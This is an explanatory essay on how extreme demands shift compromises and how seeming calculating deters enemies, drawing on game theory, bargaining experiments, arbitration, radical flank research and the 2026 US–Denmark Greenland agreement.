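# Taking extreme positions to moderate rivals, and appearing calculating to deter enemies

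## What are the two strategies?

Taking an extreme position and appearing to calculate coldly are two ways of influencing what other people do by shaping what they believe. In the first, a person demands more than he wants, hoping that a milder outcome will then look reasonable, that a compromise will land nearer to his wishes, or that an opponent will give ground. In the second, a leader appears to an enemy to decide by weighing gains and losses, hoping that the enemy will expect to lose more than it gains by attacking and so will not attack. Researchers study the first mainly in bargaining and elections, and the second mainly in war. Research on both draws on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do.

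The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped found game theory and advised the US Air Force on nuclear weapons, made a remark in 1950 that could have served either strategy. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), his obituary in *Life* magazine, reports that he said of the Soviet Union, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He added that if they said five o'clock today, he would say why not one o'clock.

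Von Neumann may simply have wanted the bombing, but his remark could also have served either strategy. If the listeners were Americans arguing over policy towards Moscow, his proposal to bomb by one o'clock would have made building a larger arsenal and waiting look restrained. If the Soviet leadership heard about the remark, they might have concluded that the Air Force took advice from people who decided on war by calculation, and that it would be unwise to let the calculation favour an attack.

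Taking extreme positions is aimed at rivals, who compete in the same debate, election or negotiation, while appearing calculating is aimed at enemies, who may use force.

### Demanding more than one wants

A hypothetical village council has to set the speed limit on the main road, which is now 50 kilometres an hour. A resident with small children would most like 30, and a shopkeeper who depends on passing trade wants to keep 50. Each figure is an ideal point, the outcome a person most wants on a line of possible outcomes. At the council meeting, the resident demands 20, which is her stated position, the outcome she publicly asks for. If most of the village would be content with 45, her ideal point of 30 is a lesser extreme, meaning that it is away from the centre but closer to it than the most extreme position on offer.

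The resident then states a position beyond her ideal point. Either the shopkeeper or the councillors who hold the votes hear it, form a new belief and act on it by voting, conceding or changing their own demands. The strategy has worked if the limit ends up nearer to 30 than it would have if she had asked for 30 outright.

What the hearer should come to believe depends on what the resident is aiming at, and people often run three different targets together.

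The resident may be trying to change how her audience judges a milder option. Councillors who would have thought a speed limit of 30 severe find it moderate after hearing a request for 20. This is a contrast effect, a change in how people judge one option because another is present. It doesn't require haggling, or even exaggeration by the resident, since a neighbour who honestly wants the road closed to cars can also make 30 seem moderate. In a political movement, such neighbours make up the radical flank, the part whose aims or tactics are more extreme than those of its moderate groups.

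She may instead be trying to shift the compromise, which doesn't require changing what the councillors think of a limit of 30. If they usually split the difference, a demand of 20 against the shopkeeper's 50 would produce a limit of 35, while an honest demand of 30 would produce 40.

Or she may be trying to change the rival's own position. The shopkeeper, who came to defend 50, may start asking for 40 before anyone has voted, perhaps because he fears losing the councillors altogether. He may also answer her 20 by demanding 60. In *Mutual Party Extremism*, the economist Ivo Welch models elections in which a party can sustain extreme candidates only if the other side is extreme too, and a little moderation among one side's voters can return both sides to moderate positions.

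A demand can work on one audience and fail with another. Suppose the councillors do come to see 30 as moderate, but the shopkeeper gets annoyed and asks for 60. Splitting the difference between 20 and 60 gives 40, the same result an honest demand would have produced.

Overshooting does not always involve deceit. Desai and Tyson (2025), in *Demanding more than what you want*, start with the politician's rule of thumb that one should ask for more than one wants or needs, and cite Ronald Reagan's claim that any negotiation was a win if he got 70% of what he asked for. But in their model, the gap between announcement and result comes from limited ability. A candidate announces a platform and, if she wins, carries it out as well as she can. The resulting policy lies between the platform and the status quo, and the more capable she is, the closer it is to the platform.

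Suppose a mayor can move the speed limit only halfway from its current level to the level she announces. To get it from 50 to 30, she has to announce 10. Voters who know her record expect 30, so the announcement doesn't deceive them. For candidates like her, we need to distinguish what they want, what they announce and what they will achieve. An extreme announcement reveals little about a candidate's wishes to listeners who don't know how much of it she can deliver.

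A sincere extremist demands a limit of 20 because she wants 20, while a tactical extremist demands it to get something else. The councillors may have no way of telling them apart on the evening of the meeting, but the two differ in what they will accept. A limit of 30 gives the tactical extremist everything she came for, but gives the sincere one only two thirds of the cut she wanted.

*Tactical Extremism* (Eguia and Giovannoni, 2019) describes a slower version of the tactic. A mainstream party with little chance of winning the next election adopts an extreme platform. This reduces its chance further, but the party gains credibility as the one most capable of delivering an alternative if voters later tire of mainstream policies. A PolicyBristol blog post based on the paper links the idea to Barry Goldwater, the Republican who lost the 1964 US presidential election, and to views once considered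 extremist that began to look more mainstream after his defeat.

The village resident hopes the council will reject 20 and settle near 30, whereas Eguia and Giovannoni's party needs voters to believe that it could and would carry out its platform.

### Seeming to calculate

The second strategy is a form of deterrence, which means preventing an act by making its expected losses exceed its expected gains. A driver who parks in a paid bay without a ticket saves 5 euros. If the fine is 60 euros and a warden comes by one time in four, the expected fine is 15 euros, so a driver who does the arithmetic buys a ticket. If the warden comes by only one time in twenty, the expected fine falls to 3 euros and the same driver takes the risk.

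Nothing physically stops the car in either case. *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1960), emphasizes that one party deters another by influencing what the other expects it to do. Schelling later used prisons to distinguish this from brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. If jail is meant to stop criminals by confining them, its success is measured by how many are locked up, but if it is meant as a threat, success is measured by how few have to be.

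A leader who uses this strategy tries to deter an enemy by building a calculating reputation, meaning that the enemy believes he weighs consequences and isn't swayed by emotion. The enemy is meant to infer that the leader will strike whenever he would benefit from it, and so avoid giving him the occasion. This inference is delicate because it covers only threats that the leader would gain from carrying out.

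Credibility is the degree to which others believe that someone will carry out a threat or promise. Suppose a father on the motorway tells two quarrelling children that he will turn round and cancel the holiday. The children know that he has paid for the holiday and badly wants it himself, so they have reason to doubt him. Schelling, who took several of his examples from bringing up his own children, observed that a punishment may hurt the parent at least as much as the child. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev states the general condition that a threat is credible only if carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest when the other side refuses.

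A father known for weighing costs carefully is in a weaker position here than one known for losing his temper. Someone using the opposite approach, the madman strategy, therefore tries to gain leverage by seeming irrational, unpredictable or indifferent to costs.

Threats also need assurance, a believable promise that the harm will not follow if the other side complies. If the father cancels the holiday even after the children fall silent, they have no reason to be quiet on the next journey. Schelling argued that the victim has to see that he can avoid the pain by complying. The prospect of certain death "may stun him, but it gives him no choice." Among nuclear powers, the lack of assurance is itself dangerous, because a country that fears a disarming surprise attack may strike first to escape it, as Schelling pointed out. Von Neumann's remark, taken as a message to Moscow, is a threat without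 assurance, because it gives an hour for the bombing but nothing that the Soviet Union could do to put it off.

### Calculating, cold and resolute

Blair wrote that von Neumann had "coldly reasoned" his way to his case for an early war, and that it was no emotional crusade. Coldness and reasoning don't always go together, and an enemy trying to predict a leader's conduct has to estimate both, along with the leader's resolve.

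A calculating person weighs consequences. In his theory, Schelling describes rational behaviour as the result of a conscious calculation of advantages, based on an explicit and consistent set of values. He doesn't specify what those values must be. A nurse who decides which of forty injured passengers to treat first is calculating, and she does so because she cares about all of them.

A cold person gives little weight to suffering. A New Republic reviewer of a von Neumann biography described postwar thinking about the bomb as "a calculus that could discount the lives of civilians", which combines coldness with calculation. A person can also be cold without calculating, like a driver who speeds past a school without thinking about the children or the fine.

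A resolute person accepts heavy losses. A worker who stays on strike for six months and runs through her savings is resolute, whether she does so out of loyalty or because she has calculated that the strike will succeed. A calculating person can be irresolute, like a landlord who threatens to sue a tenant over 200 euros of damage but drops the matter after learning what the lawyer charges.

Calculation, coldness and resolve each support a different prediction about how a leader will act. An enemy who thinks a leader is calculating should expect him to abandon a threat once it no longer benefits him. An enemy who thinks the leader is cold should expect the prospect of civilian deaths to do little to restrain him, and one who thinks the leader is resolute should expect him to continue despite heavy losses. An enemy who knows only that a leader is calculating cannot predict what the leader will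 do, because that depends on how much the leader minds deaths and how much loss he will accept.

Resolve is also hard to observe. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* compares the situation to poker, where each player sees his own hand and has to guess at the others'. Leaders have reason to exaggerate their resolve, because an opponent who thinks they are determined will make a better offer.

### Talk, signals and bluffs

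Both strategies therefore have the problem that anyone can say anything. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false. A job applicant says that he works well under pressure, but lazy and nervous applicants say it too, so the employer learns very little. A costly signal is informative because a bluffer would lose too much by imitating it. A manufacturer who guarantees a kettle for ten years will lose little if the kettles are good and a lot if they are bad, so the guarantee is better evidence of quality than the word "durable" on the box.

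A bluff is a threat or demand that the speaker would not carry out or insist on if someone tested it. At a flea market, a woman says that 40 euros for a lamp is her last offer and walks away. The stallholder lets her go, and ten minutes later she returns with 50. Because he sees only her retreat, he cannot be sure that she was bluffing. She may have meant it and then found that she wanted the lamp more than she had thought. Schelling makes the same point about governments in a passage that Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026) reproduces, saying that nations do bluff but also make sincere threats and then change their minds.

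Reputation is what others expect of a person from past conduct. A teacher who took marks off every late essay last year gets this year's essays on time without repeating the threat. The whole aim of appearing calculating is to build a particular kind of reputation, but for someone who takes extreme positions, reputation is more of a hazard. If the resident demands 20 and then settles cheerfully for 30, the councillors will add ten to the next figure she names. They may also stop believing her when she says she will take them to court.

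## How can an extreme demand change a compromise?

Asking for a limit of 20 helped the resident only because the councillors split the difference between her demand and the shopkeeper's. If they had voted on the possible limits in pairs, asking for 20 might not have helped her. Whether exaggeration helps depends on the rule that turns demands into an outcome, and on what happens if the two sides fail to agree.

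### Averages and medians

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla have to decide what percentage of a grant to spend on repairs. Anna wants 30, Ben wants 50 and Carla wants 80. Each writes down a number from 0 to 100, and the chair takes the average. If all three are honest, the result is 53.3.

Anna can do better by writing 0, which brings the average down to 43.3. Carla can reply by writing 100, which brings it back to 50. The demands of 0, 50 and 100 are an equilibrium, meaning nobody can get a better result by changing only their own number. Anna wants a lower average but can't write a number below 0, Carla wants a higher one but can't go above 100, and Ben has exactly what he wants.

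The exaggeration has moved the result by only 3.3 points, which slightly helps Anna and hurts Carla. Yet neither can safely stop exaggerating. If Anna went back to an honest 30 while Carla stayed at 100, the average would rise to 60.

Moderates can have reason to exaggerate too. Ben writes his true figure in the equilibrium only because Anna's and Carla's figures cancel each other out. If Anna had written 0 and Carla had written her true figure of 80, Ben could have written 70 to bring the result back to 50.

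Mutual exaggeration also favours the side with more people. Suppose Ben wants 20 instead of 50. Honest demands would average 43.3, because Carla wants a much higher figure than the other two. If everyone exaggerates, Anna and Ben both write 0, Carla writes 100, and the average falls to 33.3. It falls because Anna and Ben can lower their figures by a combined 50 points, while Carla can raise hers by only 20.

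Now suppose that the chair takes the median, the middle number of the three, and that Ben again wants 50. Honest demands of 30, 50 and 80 give 50. If Anna exaggerates and writes 0, the median is still 50. She could change it only by writing a number above 50, which would move the result further from the 30 she wants. Whatever the others write, she can't do better than writing 30.

Majority voting works the same way if people always vote for whichever option is closer to their ideal point. If Anna proposed 40 against 50, Ben and Carla would outvote her, and if Carla proposed 60, Anna and Ben would outvote her. An extreme demand is therefore more useful with a chair who blends opinions than with a committee that votes, unless hearing it changes what the voters in the middle want.

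People rarely exaggerate as far as the scale allows, partly because they dislike misstating their views and partly because they worry about their reputations. Iyer and Yoganarasimhan (2018), in *Polarization in Group Interactions*, add this reluctance to an averaging model. Two people each know only their own ideal point. They state their positions at the same time, and a neutral third party carries out the average. Each person tries to minimise

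r(x − a)² + (1 − r)(x − m)²

where x is her ideal point, a is her stated position, m is the average of the two stated positions, and r, a number between 0 and 1, is how much she minds misstating her view compared with how much she minds a bad outcome.

Suppose a compromise is the average of two people's stated positions, and each person cares about both getting the compromise they want and stating their true position. If r is the weight they put on stating their true position, and positions are measured from the centre of the range of likely views, their best stated position is 2(1 + r)/(1 + 3r) times their ideal point. Someone who cares equally about both has an r of 0.5 and exaggerates by 20%. On a scale centred on 50, a person who wants 30 will then ask for 26, and a person who wants 80 will ask for 86. The compromise is 56, when honesty would have produced 55.

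In this model, people with extreme views exaggerate by more points than moderates because they expect the outcome to be further from what they want. Iyer and Yoganarasimhan also find that exaggeration shrinks as groups grow. With an r of 0.5, the same calculation for ten people gives about 9% instead of 20%.

The order of speaking also matters. Someone who speaks second can hear the first position and correct for it, so everyone in the model would rather go last, and people with extreme views would value deciding the order most. Speaking in turn leads to a more moderate outcome than speaking at the same time if the two people have similar views, but a less moderate one if their views are far apart.

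### Arbitrators who split and arbitrators who choose

When two sides in a pay dispute can't agree, they may hand the decision to an arbitrator. If the arbitrator splits the difference, a union facing an employer's offer of 3% will get 5% by demanding 7%, and 7% by demanding 11%. The union therefore gains by demanding more, and the employer gains by offering less. Neither side wants to make concessions before the hearing, because each concession would shift the midpoint against it.

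In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator has to choose one side's figure and can't award anything in between. The economist Carl Stevens proposed the method in 1966, and Major League Baseball has used it for players' salaries since 1974. The arbitrator picks the offer closer to what he considers fair. If he thinks a 5% raise is fair, a union that demands 11% against an employer's offer of 3% will get 3%.

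Usually, neither side knows what the arbitrator will consider fair. Suppose the union expects the employer to offer 3% and thinks the arbitrator is equally likely to consider any figure from 3% to 7% fair. The union can then compare its possible demands.

| Union's demand | Result if the arbitrator splits the difference | Chance of winning under final-offer arbitration | Average result under final-offer arbitration |
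|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 75% | 4.5% |
| 7% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 9% | 6% | 25% | 4.5% |
| 11% | 7% | 0% | 3% |

When the arbitrator splits the difference, each extra percentage point the union demands adds half a point to the award. When he has to choose one side's figure, the union's best demand is 7%, because the larger raise from a higher demand wouldn't make up for the lower chance of winning it. By the same reasoning, the employer's best offer is 3%.

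So final-offer arbitration limits exaggeration without removing it. Both sides expect the arbitrator's fair figure to be 5% on average, yet each makes an offer two points away from it. Their offers would be closer together if they were more certain of his opinion, and both would offer 5% if both knew he thought it fair.

Arbitrators who can choose any figure split the difference less mechanically than assumed in the table. Farber and Bazerman (1986), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, gave professional arbitrators hypothetical wage disputes and found that they weighed the offers against the facts of the case. The arbitrators gave less weight to offers that were further apart. An arbitrator may therefore ignore a union's demand for 30% altogether.

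### How a radical's threat helps a moderate

Anna and the union could affect the outcome only by changing the numbers that someone else would combine or choose between. An extreme demand can also have an effect because the person making it will do harm if the other side refuses, and a more moderate group may benefit.

Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, model two activist groups that want the same thing from two companies. The issue is internet privacy. The companies, Adcom and Tracker, have each developed a way to identify people's computers for advertisers. A moderate group, PrivacyPlus, offers to work with one of the companies and endorse it. A radical group, Stryker, threatens to drive away the companies' advertisers. They measure the strength of a privacy policy by the advertising revenue the company gives up.

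The game goes as follows:

1. PrivacyPlus decides how much money to give to Stryker's campaign, which determines how much harm Stryker can do. (In another version, Stryker moves first and asks for the money.)
2. Both companies, knowing the threat, offer PrivacyPlus a privacy policy of a certain strength.
3. PrivacyPlus chooses one company. That company adopts the policy it offered and gains $20 from the endorsement.
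4. Stryker campaigns against the other company, which gives in by adopting a policy that costs it as much as the campaign would have.

Suppose Stryker can do $30 of harm, so the company that PrivacyPlus turns down loses $30. The company it chooses gains $20 from the endorsement but gives up whatever it offered, so an offer of $50 would also leave it $30 worse off. At any lower offer, each company would rather be chosen, so they outbid each other until they reach $50. Without Stryker, the bidding would stop at $20, the value of the endorsement. Stryker's threat therefore adds $30 to the offer PrivacyPlus receives, even though PrivacyPlus never makes that threat itself.

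The companies pay more because losing has become more expensive. They don't have to find PrivacyPlus any more reasonable than before, as they would in a contrast effect. Baron and colleagues treat the two as separate forms of the radical flank effect, and in their experiment people's perceptions of the activists had little influence on the bidding or the funding of Stryker.

The researchers recruited people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and obtained 837 usable responses. Each person was paid about a dollar to read a briefing and play one role, without meeting the other players online. The researchers then combined their choices by drawing players at random and running the game 120,000 times for each version.

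For harms of $30, $45 and $52, the model predicts that the companies will offer $50, $65 and $72 if PrivacyPlus has no favourite. The people playing the companies offered more on average as the threatened harm rose, but $8 to $14 less than predicted. Baron and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the companies' uncertainty about which of them PrivacyPlus preferred. The people playing PrivacyPlus did tend to favour Adcom, which already had a basic privacy policy. Although the offers they saw from the two companies were equally good on average, 69% chose Adcom.

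The rise in offers is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers excluded anyone who lowered an offer when the harm increased, because they might have misunderstood the game, so the remaining offers could hardly fall as the harm grew. The players also had tables showing what each combination of offers would pay. Baron and colleagues say they designed the experiment to calibrate the model, not to test it.

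The moderates' contributions are more informative. A first contribution of $10 raised the harm Stryker could do from $30 to $45, while a second raised it only to $52. Players who cared only about what PrivacyPlus achieved should therefore have given $10, and players who cared about what both groups achieved should have given $20. Of the 161 people in this role, half gave $10, 17% gave $20 and 32% gave nothing, so about two thirds paid to make the radicals more dangerous. The moderates had read that their appeal to the companies depended on the harm Stryker could do, but not that a contribution would raise the offers.

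When other players could set campaign spending separately for each company, they spent about $12 against Adcom and about $20 against Tracker. A company that had already conceded something faced a milder threat, and the people playing Adcom had made lower offers than those playing Tracker.

The arrangement depends on the assurance that Stryker will leave the chosen company alone, as it does in the model. If Stryker attacked both companies regardless, working with PrivacyPlus would protect neither, and offers would fall back to the $20 that the endorsement is worth.

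In practice, radical groups don't always hold back. The office-supplies chain Staples stopped buying from a paper company accused of deforestation in Indonesia. After the paper company signed a forest pledge, Staples resumed buying from it and agreed to work with Greenpeace on monitoring the pledge. The Rainforest Action Network, a more confrontational group, kept criticising Staples and protested at its stores. Baron and colleagues think this pressure made Greenpeace a more attractive partner. They also warn that when a company works with moderates, some confrontational groups may back off while more radical ones carry on.

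### Good cops and hardline delegates

In the good-cop/bad-cop tactic, one negotiator makes harsh demands so that the other side will settle with a milder colleague. For example, a couple looks at a used car priced at 9,000 euros. He says it's worth 6,000 at most and heads for the door. She stays behind and tells the seller she could probably talk her husband into 7,500.

The seller may accept because he fears losing the sale or because 7,500 sounds generous after 6,000. But he may notice that the couple share a bank account and treat them as one buyer who has offered 7,500. Greenpeace and the Rainforest Action Network avoid this problem because they are separate organisations, and neither can make the other stop.

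The order in which tough and cooperative negotiators appear seems to matter. In bargaining experiments by Hilty and Carnevale (*Black-Hat/White-Hat Strategy in Bilateral Negotiation*, 1993), a tough negotiator followed by a cooperative one drew larger concessions than the reverse order.

A hardline delegate bargains on another person's behalf and is less willing to settle than that person would be. Suppose the owner of a warehouse would accept as little as 400,000 euros for it and a buyer would pay up to 600,000. If each knows the other's limit and they split the difference, the price is 500,000. If the owner sends an agent who refuses anything below 500,000, splitting the difference between 500,000 and 600,000 raises the price to 550,000. But if the agent refuses anything below 650,000, there is no sale, and the owner loses a deal that both sides wanted.

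In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described two ways to use an agent to make a refusal to settle more believable. A person can give the agent instructions that are difficult to change, or choose an agent whose incentives differ from his own. Schelling's example of the second was car insurance. A driver who threatens to sue over a dented door may well drop the matter, while an insurance company has to consider how its reputation will affect later claims.

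Either way, the buyer has to know about the agent's limits and believe that the owner won't overrule them. If the buyer can ring the owner and get a different answer, the agent's stubbornness won't help the owner. If the owner keeps the instructions secret, the buyer may take the agent's refusal for an ordinary bluff and walk away from a price he would have paid.

### What happens to extreme opening offers

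Most bargaining has no chair or arbitrator, and both sides can leave, but people still tend to settle in the middle. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake, Larsen and Tadelis, 2020) examined more than 25 million eBay listings where buyers and sellers could haggle, and found that they often proposed and accepted a price halfway between the two latest offers. If the other side behaves like this, a more extreme opening offer will get a better price for the person making it, provided the other side keeps haggling.

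Laboratory studies support this. In *First Offers as Anchors* (2001), Galinsky and Mussweiler had pairs of people negotiate sales, including one of a pharmaceutical plant. Whichever side made the first offer got a better price, and the size of that offer strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the recipient focused on information that undermined the offer, such as the other side's alternatives to a deal or the recipient's own target price.

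In *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, Orr and Guthrie (2006) combined the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of about 0.5 between the opening figure and the final one. Differences in the opening figure therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in settlements. Part of the effect may come from anchoring, a bias in which a number people have just heard pulls their estimates towards it.

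An extreme offer can also end the negotiation. Schweinsberg and colleagues (2012), in *Starting High and Ending with Nothing*, found that extreme first offers offended recipients and made them more likely to walk away, particularly when they had little power.

The ultimatum game is a simpler test of how much people will give up by refusing. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can only accept or refuse. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Across many experiments, people have refused offers of less than a fifth of the money about half the time. Unlike a haggler, the proposer can't improve a bad offer, so this figure probably overstates the danger of opening high in an ordinary negotiation.

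Studies that include only completed deals make extreme offers seem better than they are. For example, a woman might be selling a bicycle that a shop would buy for 400 euros. If she opens at 600, she settles at 500 in 95% of cases. If she opens at 800, she settles at 560, but half of her buyers walk away and she has to sell to the shop. The higher opening adds 60 euros to the price of a completed deal, but her average gain over the shop's price falls from 95 euros to 80 because she has to sell to the shop more often.

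### The demand for Greenland

In January 2026 the United States made an extreme opening demand of its allies. President Donald Trump announced tariffs on goods from Denmark and seven other European countries, to remain until they reached a deal for the "Complete and Total purchase of Greenland", according to Axios' *Trump announces tariffs on 8 NATO allies* (2026). The rate would be 10% from February and 25% from June. Earlier that week, Trump had said that anything less than American control of the island would be "unacceptable", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Greenland latest*.

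On 22 September, after months of quiet negotiations, Trump and the leaders of Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement about the island. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* reaffirms Danish sovereignty and recognises the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. It allows the United States to expand its existing base at Pituffik and open defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. The United States may also propose further sites, but the parties must agree on the details. If they can't do so within 90 days, the matter goes to deputy ministers and then ministers.

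The United States obtained other terms too. According to ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026), countries outside NATO may not set up military installations or keep forces in Greenland. The agreement has no end date, and if Greenland becomes independent, it will stay in NATO and take over Denmark's obligations under the deal. The agreement also limits investment by certain foreign countries in sensitive industries.

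Both parliaments have since approved the agreement without opposition, with the Danish parliament voting 109 to 0 on 19 November, as ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026) reported. The agreement takes effect once Denmark and Greenland formally notify the United States.

On a scale where 0 is the arrangements that existed before 2026 and 100 is a purchase, the result is close to 0. A halfway compromise would have meant something like shared sovereignty, but the United States gained no sovereignty. The demand may still have worked if a plain request for more bases would have produced even less.

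McFaul (2026), in *Trump’s ‘Historic’ Greenland Deal Is Old Wine in New Bottles*, argues that the United States could have gained nearly as much without an extreme demand. McFaul, a critic of Trump who worked in the Obama White House, points out that a 1951 agreement already gave the United States wide rights to run bases in agreed areas of Greenland, and that it had more than a dozen there during the Cold War. He also thinks Denmark would never have let Russia or China build a base. The limits on foreign investment are the most significant concession he can find, and he doubts even those will change much in practice.

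Svendsen (2026), in *Trump’s Greenland Deal*, likewise considers the gains modest and largely available without coercion. The Atlantic Council's *Three things to know about Trump’s Greenland deal* (2026) is more favourable, describing several important changes to the status quo. These judgements are compatible, since an important change could still have been available without coercion. The case for the demand is strongest for the terms that the 1951 agreement lacked, such as the investment limits and the bar on non-NATO forces, because Denmark and Greenland might not have put those in writing without pressure.

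Even if the pressure produced the concessions, the size of the demand may not be the reason. Trump asked for the whole island and also threatened tariffs and a takeover. The Danes may have conceded to avoid the threatened harm, as the companies in the activist model do. A smaller demand backed by the same threats might have gained as much.

The Danish foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, attributed the agreement to a change in the American position. "The Americans started somewhere different from where we ended up," he told the Danish broadcaster DR, according to Xinhua's *Danish, Greenlandic leaders welcome U.S. security deal as trust concerns linger* (2026). We would expect such a change whether Trump had overstated his demand from the start or had wanted the island and given up. Rasmussen also had a reason to stress how far the Americans had moved, since he had to win approval for the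 deal at home.

The demand also did harm that doesn't appear in the agreement. Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, welcomed the deal but said rebuilding trust among his people would take time. Svendsen thinks the damage to transatlantic relations will last.

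## Does an extreme alternative make a milder one look moderate?

Trump's demand for Greenland came with threats, so we can't tell from the agreement whether asking for the whole island made a request for bases seem more reasonable. A contrast effect can occur without a threat. In the village, a request for 20 could make a limit of 30 more popular even if the person who asked for 20 can't harm the councillors and nobody plans to split the difference.

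An extreme proposal could help a milder one in several ways, with different consequences, but writers on politics often call any of them a shift in the Overton window.

### Ranges, compromises and anchors

People judge how extreme an option is partly by where it falls between the ends of the range they have in mind. This is the range effect. In a theory that the psychologist Allen Parducci published in 1965, an option's place in the range is

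(x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where x is the option, and the lowest and highest are the ends of the range.

If the council is considering limits of 30 and 50, 30 scores 0 and 50 scores 1. When a neighbour proposes 20, the score of 30 rises to a third while 50 stays at 1. A limit of 30 now looks milder than 50, although nobody has learned anything new about the road. The shopkeeper can cancel this advantage by getting a friend to propose 60. Then 30 scores a quarter and 50 scores three quarters, so they are again equally far from the middle.

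People tend to pick the middle option of three, perhaps because it is the easiest to justify. This is called the compromise effect, and it can occur even if people don't change their minds about how extreme each option is. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky asked people to choose between a camera costing about $170 and a better one costing about $240, and half chose each. When a different group could also choose a camera costing about $470, 57% took the $240 one and 22% took the cheapest. A councillor choosing between speed limits of 20, 30 and 50 may pick 30 for the same reason, while still thinking that 30 is very slow.

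Anchoring, which may also help extreme opening offers, can change a person's own estimate. A councillor who would have guessed that 40 was a safe speed might guess 35 after hearing 20 proposed. A contrast effect would instead leave his guess at 40 and make 30 look milder.

One explanation of anchoring makes it more like the range effect. In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons propose that people stay near an anchor partly because they dislike making adjustments that feel extreme. They tested this in seven studies with 5,279 participants. In several studies, participants saw an expert's prediction of the total points in a basketball game and then made their own. The last digit of each participant's phone number determined how far they could move from the expert's figure.

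In one study, people who could move by at most 6 points moved the full 6 points 44% of the time, while people who could move by up to 15 points moved by 6 or more 57% of the time. A change of 6 points apparently felt more extreme when it was the largest one available. Everyone knew that the limit came from a phone number, so it gave them no information about the game.

The people with a wide range might also have anchored on its far end. To rule this out, Lewis and colleagues ran a further study that showed everyone the same row of numbers and varied only which ones people could select, and they found the same pattern.

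In the village, the anchor would be the present limit of 50. If 30 is the lowest limit proposed, choosing it means making the largest cut on offer. If someone also proposes 20, cutting to 30 is only two thirds of the largest cut. This suggests that an extreme proposal could make a big change feel less drastic, but it is an extrapolation, since Lewis and colleagues studied predictions and prices, not policies.

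### What the Overton window adds

In the 1990s, Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, wanted to explain what think tanks are for. He arranged the possible policies on an issue from the most government control to the least, and argued that politicians can support only those within a certain range, or window, without risking their seats. Anyone who wants a policy outside that window should therefore try to change public opinion before lobbying politicians. His colleagues named the window after him when he died in 2003.

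Overton described how a think tank could publish arguments for an unpopular policy until it had persuaded enough people to accept it. In the 2000s, political bloggers turned the idea into a tactic in which activists argue for something outrageous so that what they really want falls inside the window.

If the window moves, the change should last, and the extreme proposal itself should become more acceptable. People who once laughed at 20 would come to see it as something a sensible councillor could support. A range effect could disappear as soon as the councillors forgot about the request for 20, and it would make 30 look milder without making 20 any more acceptable.

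Testing for a lasting shift in the window would require following opinion on the extreme proposal for years and separating the proposal's effect from that of other arguments and events that might have won people over. Most experiments last a few minutes and measure opinion of the milder option, so they can provide evidence for a range effect but very little for a lasting shift.

### Extreme policies and extreme candidates

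Six survey experiments on American policy issues provide the most direct evidence for a range effect in politics. Respondents saw two mainstream policies, one moderately liberal and one moderately conservative. Some also saw an extreme policy on one side. This made the mainstream policy on the same side look more centrist, and support for it rose.

The respondents' own views on the issues showed no sign of changing, but support for a policy can rise without such a change. Suppose a voter places herself at 5 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). She places the mainstream liberal policy at 2.5 and the conservative one at 7, so the conservative policy is closer to her. After reading about a far more liberal policy, she moves the mainstream liberal one to 3.5. It is now 1.5 points from her, while the conservative policy is still 2 points away, so she switches to the liberal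 policy even though her own position is still 5.

This fits a range effect better than persuasion or a moving window, at least over the length of a survey. It also means the tactic might sway only voters who find the two mainstream policies about equally close to their own views. A voter who places herself at 1 prefers the liberal policy, and a voter at 9 prefers the conservative one, whether or not the extreme policy is included.

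The effects differed in size between samples. Respondents recruited through Mechanical Turk were more liberal than the public and may also have read the questions more carefully than respondents from a polling firm. If attention explains the difference, the tactic may work less well on voters who don't pay close attention to the news.

Extreme candidates may have a similar effect. Chen and Wang (2019), in *Extreme Candidates as the Beneficent Spoiler?*, ran survey experiments in the United States and Taiwan and found support for a range effect on how people vote. A mainstream candidate looked more moderate to voters when an extreme candidate entered the race on the same side.

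But an extreme candidate can take votes from the mainstream one. Many people still blame Ralph Nader, who ran to the left of Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election, for Gore's defeat. Suppose a mainstream candidate trails by 48% to 52%, and a radical enters and takes 3 points from her. She now trails by 7 points instead of 4. Each 1% of voters she wins from her opponent narrows the gap by 2 points, so she ends up better off only if looking more moderate wins her more than 1.5% of voters. An extreme policy proposal doesn't split the vote this way, because nobody votes for it instead of a candidate.

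### Civil rights and the money for moderates

In *The Politics of Women's Liberation* (1975), the political scientist Jo Freeman observed that the more radical feminists in the American women's movement provided a flank beside which other feminist groups could appear respectable.

The sociologist Herbert Haines then studied the idea systematically and coined the term "radical flank effect". In *Radical Flank Effects*, he uses it for both the harm and the benefit that radical groups bring to moderate ones. Whether a group counts as radical depends on how legitimate its aims, language and tactics seem to outsiders, so one audience may see a group as moderate while another sees it as radical.

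In a 1984 article, Haines tracked donations to seven major civil rights organisations, as Waging Nonviolence (2022) recounts. He found that outside funding for moderate organisations grew as other parts of the movement became more radical. If radicals had discredited the whole movement, one would expect donors to have turned away from the moderates as Black Power spread and riots broke out in American cities during the 1960s. Haines concluded that the radicals had probably helped to bring in the money.

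The timing fits a radical flank effect, but any of several other developments in the 1960s could have raised donations without help from the radicals. The moderate organisations ran successful campaigns, people saw attacks on peaceful marchers on television, and the economy grew.

Cause and effect may also run the other way, with the moderates' success producing the radicals. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) point out in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is attracting most of the attention and support.

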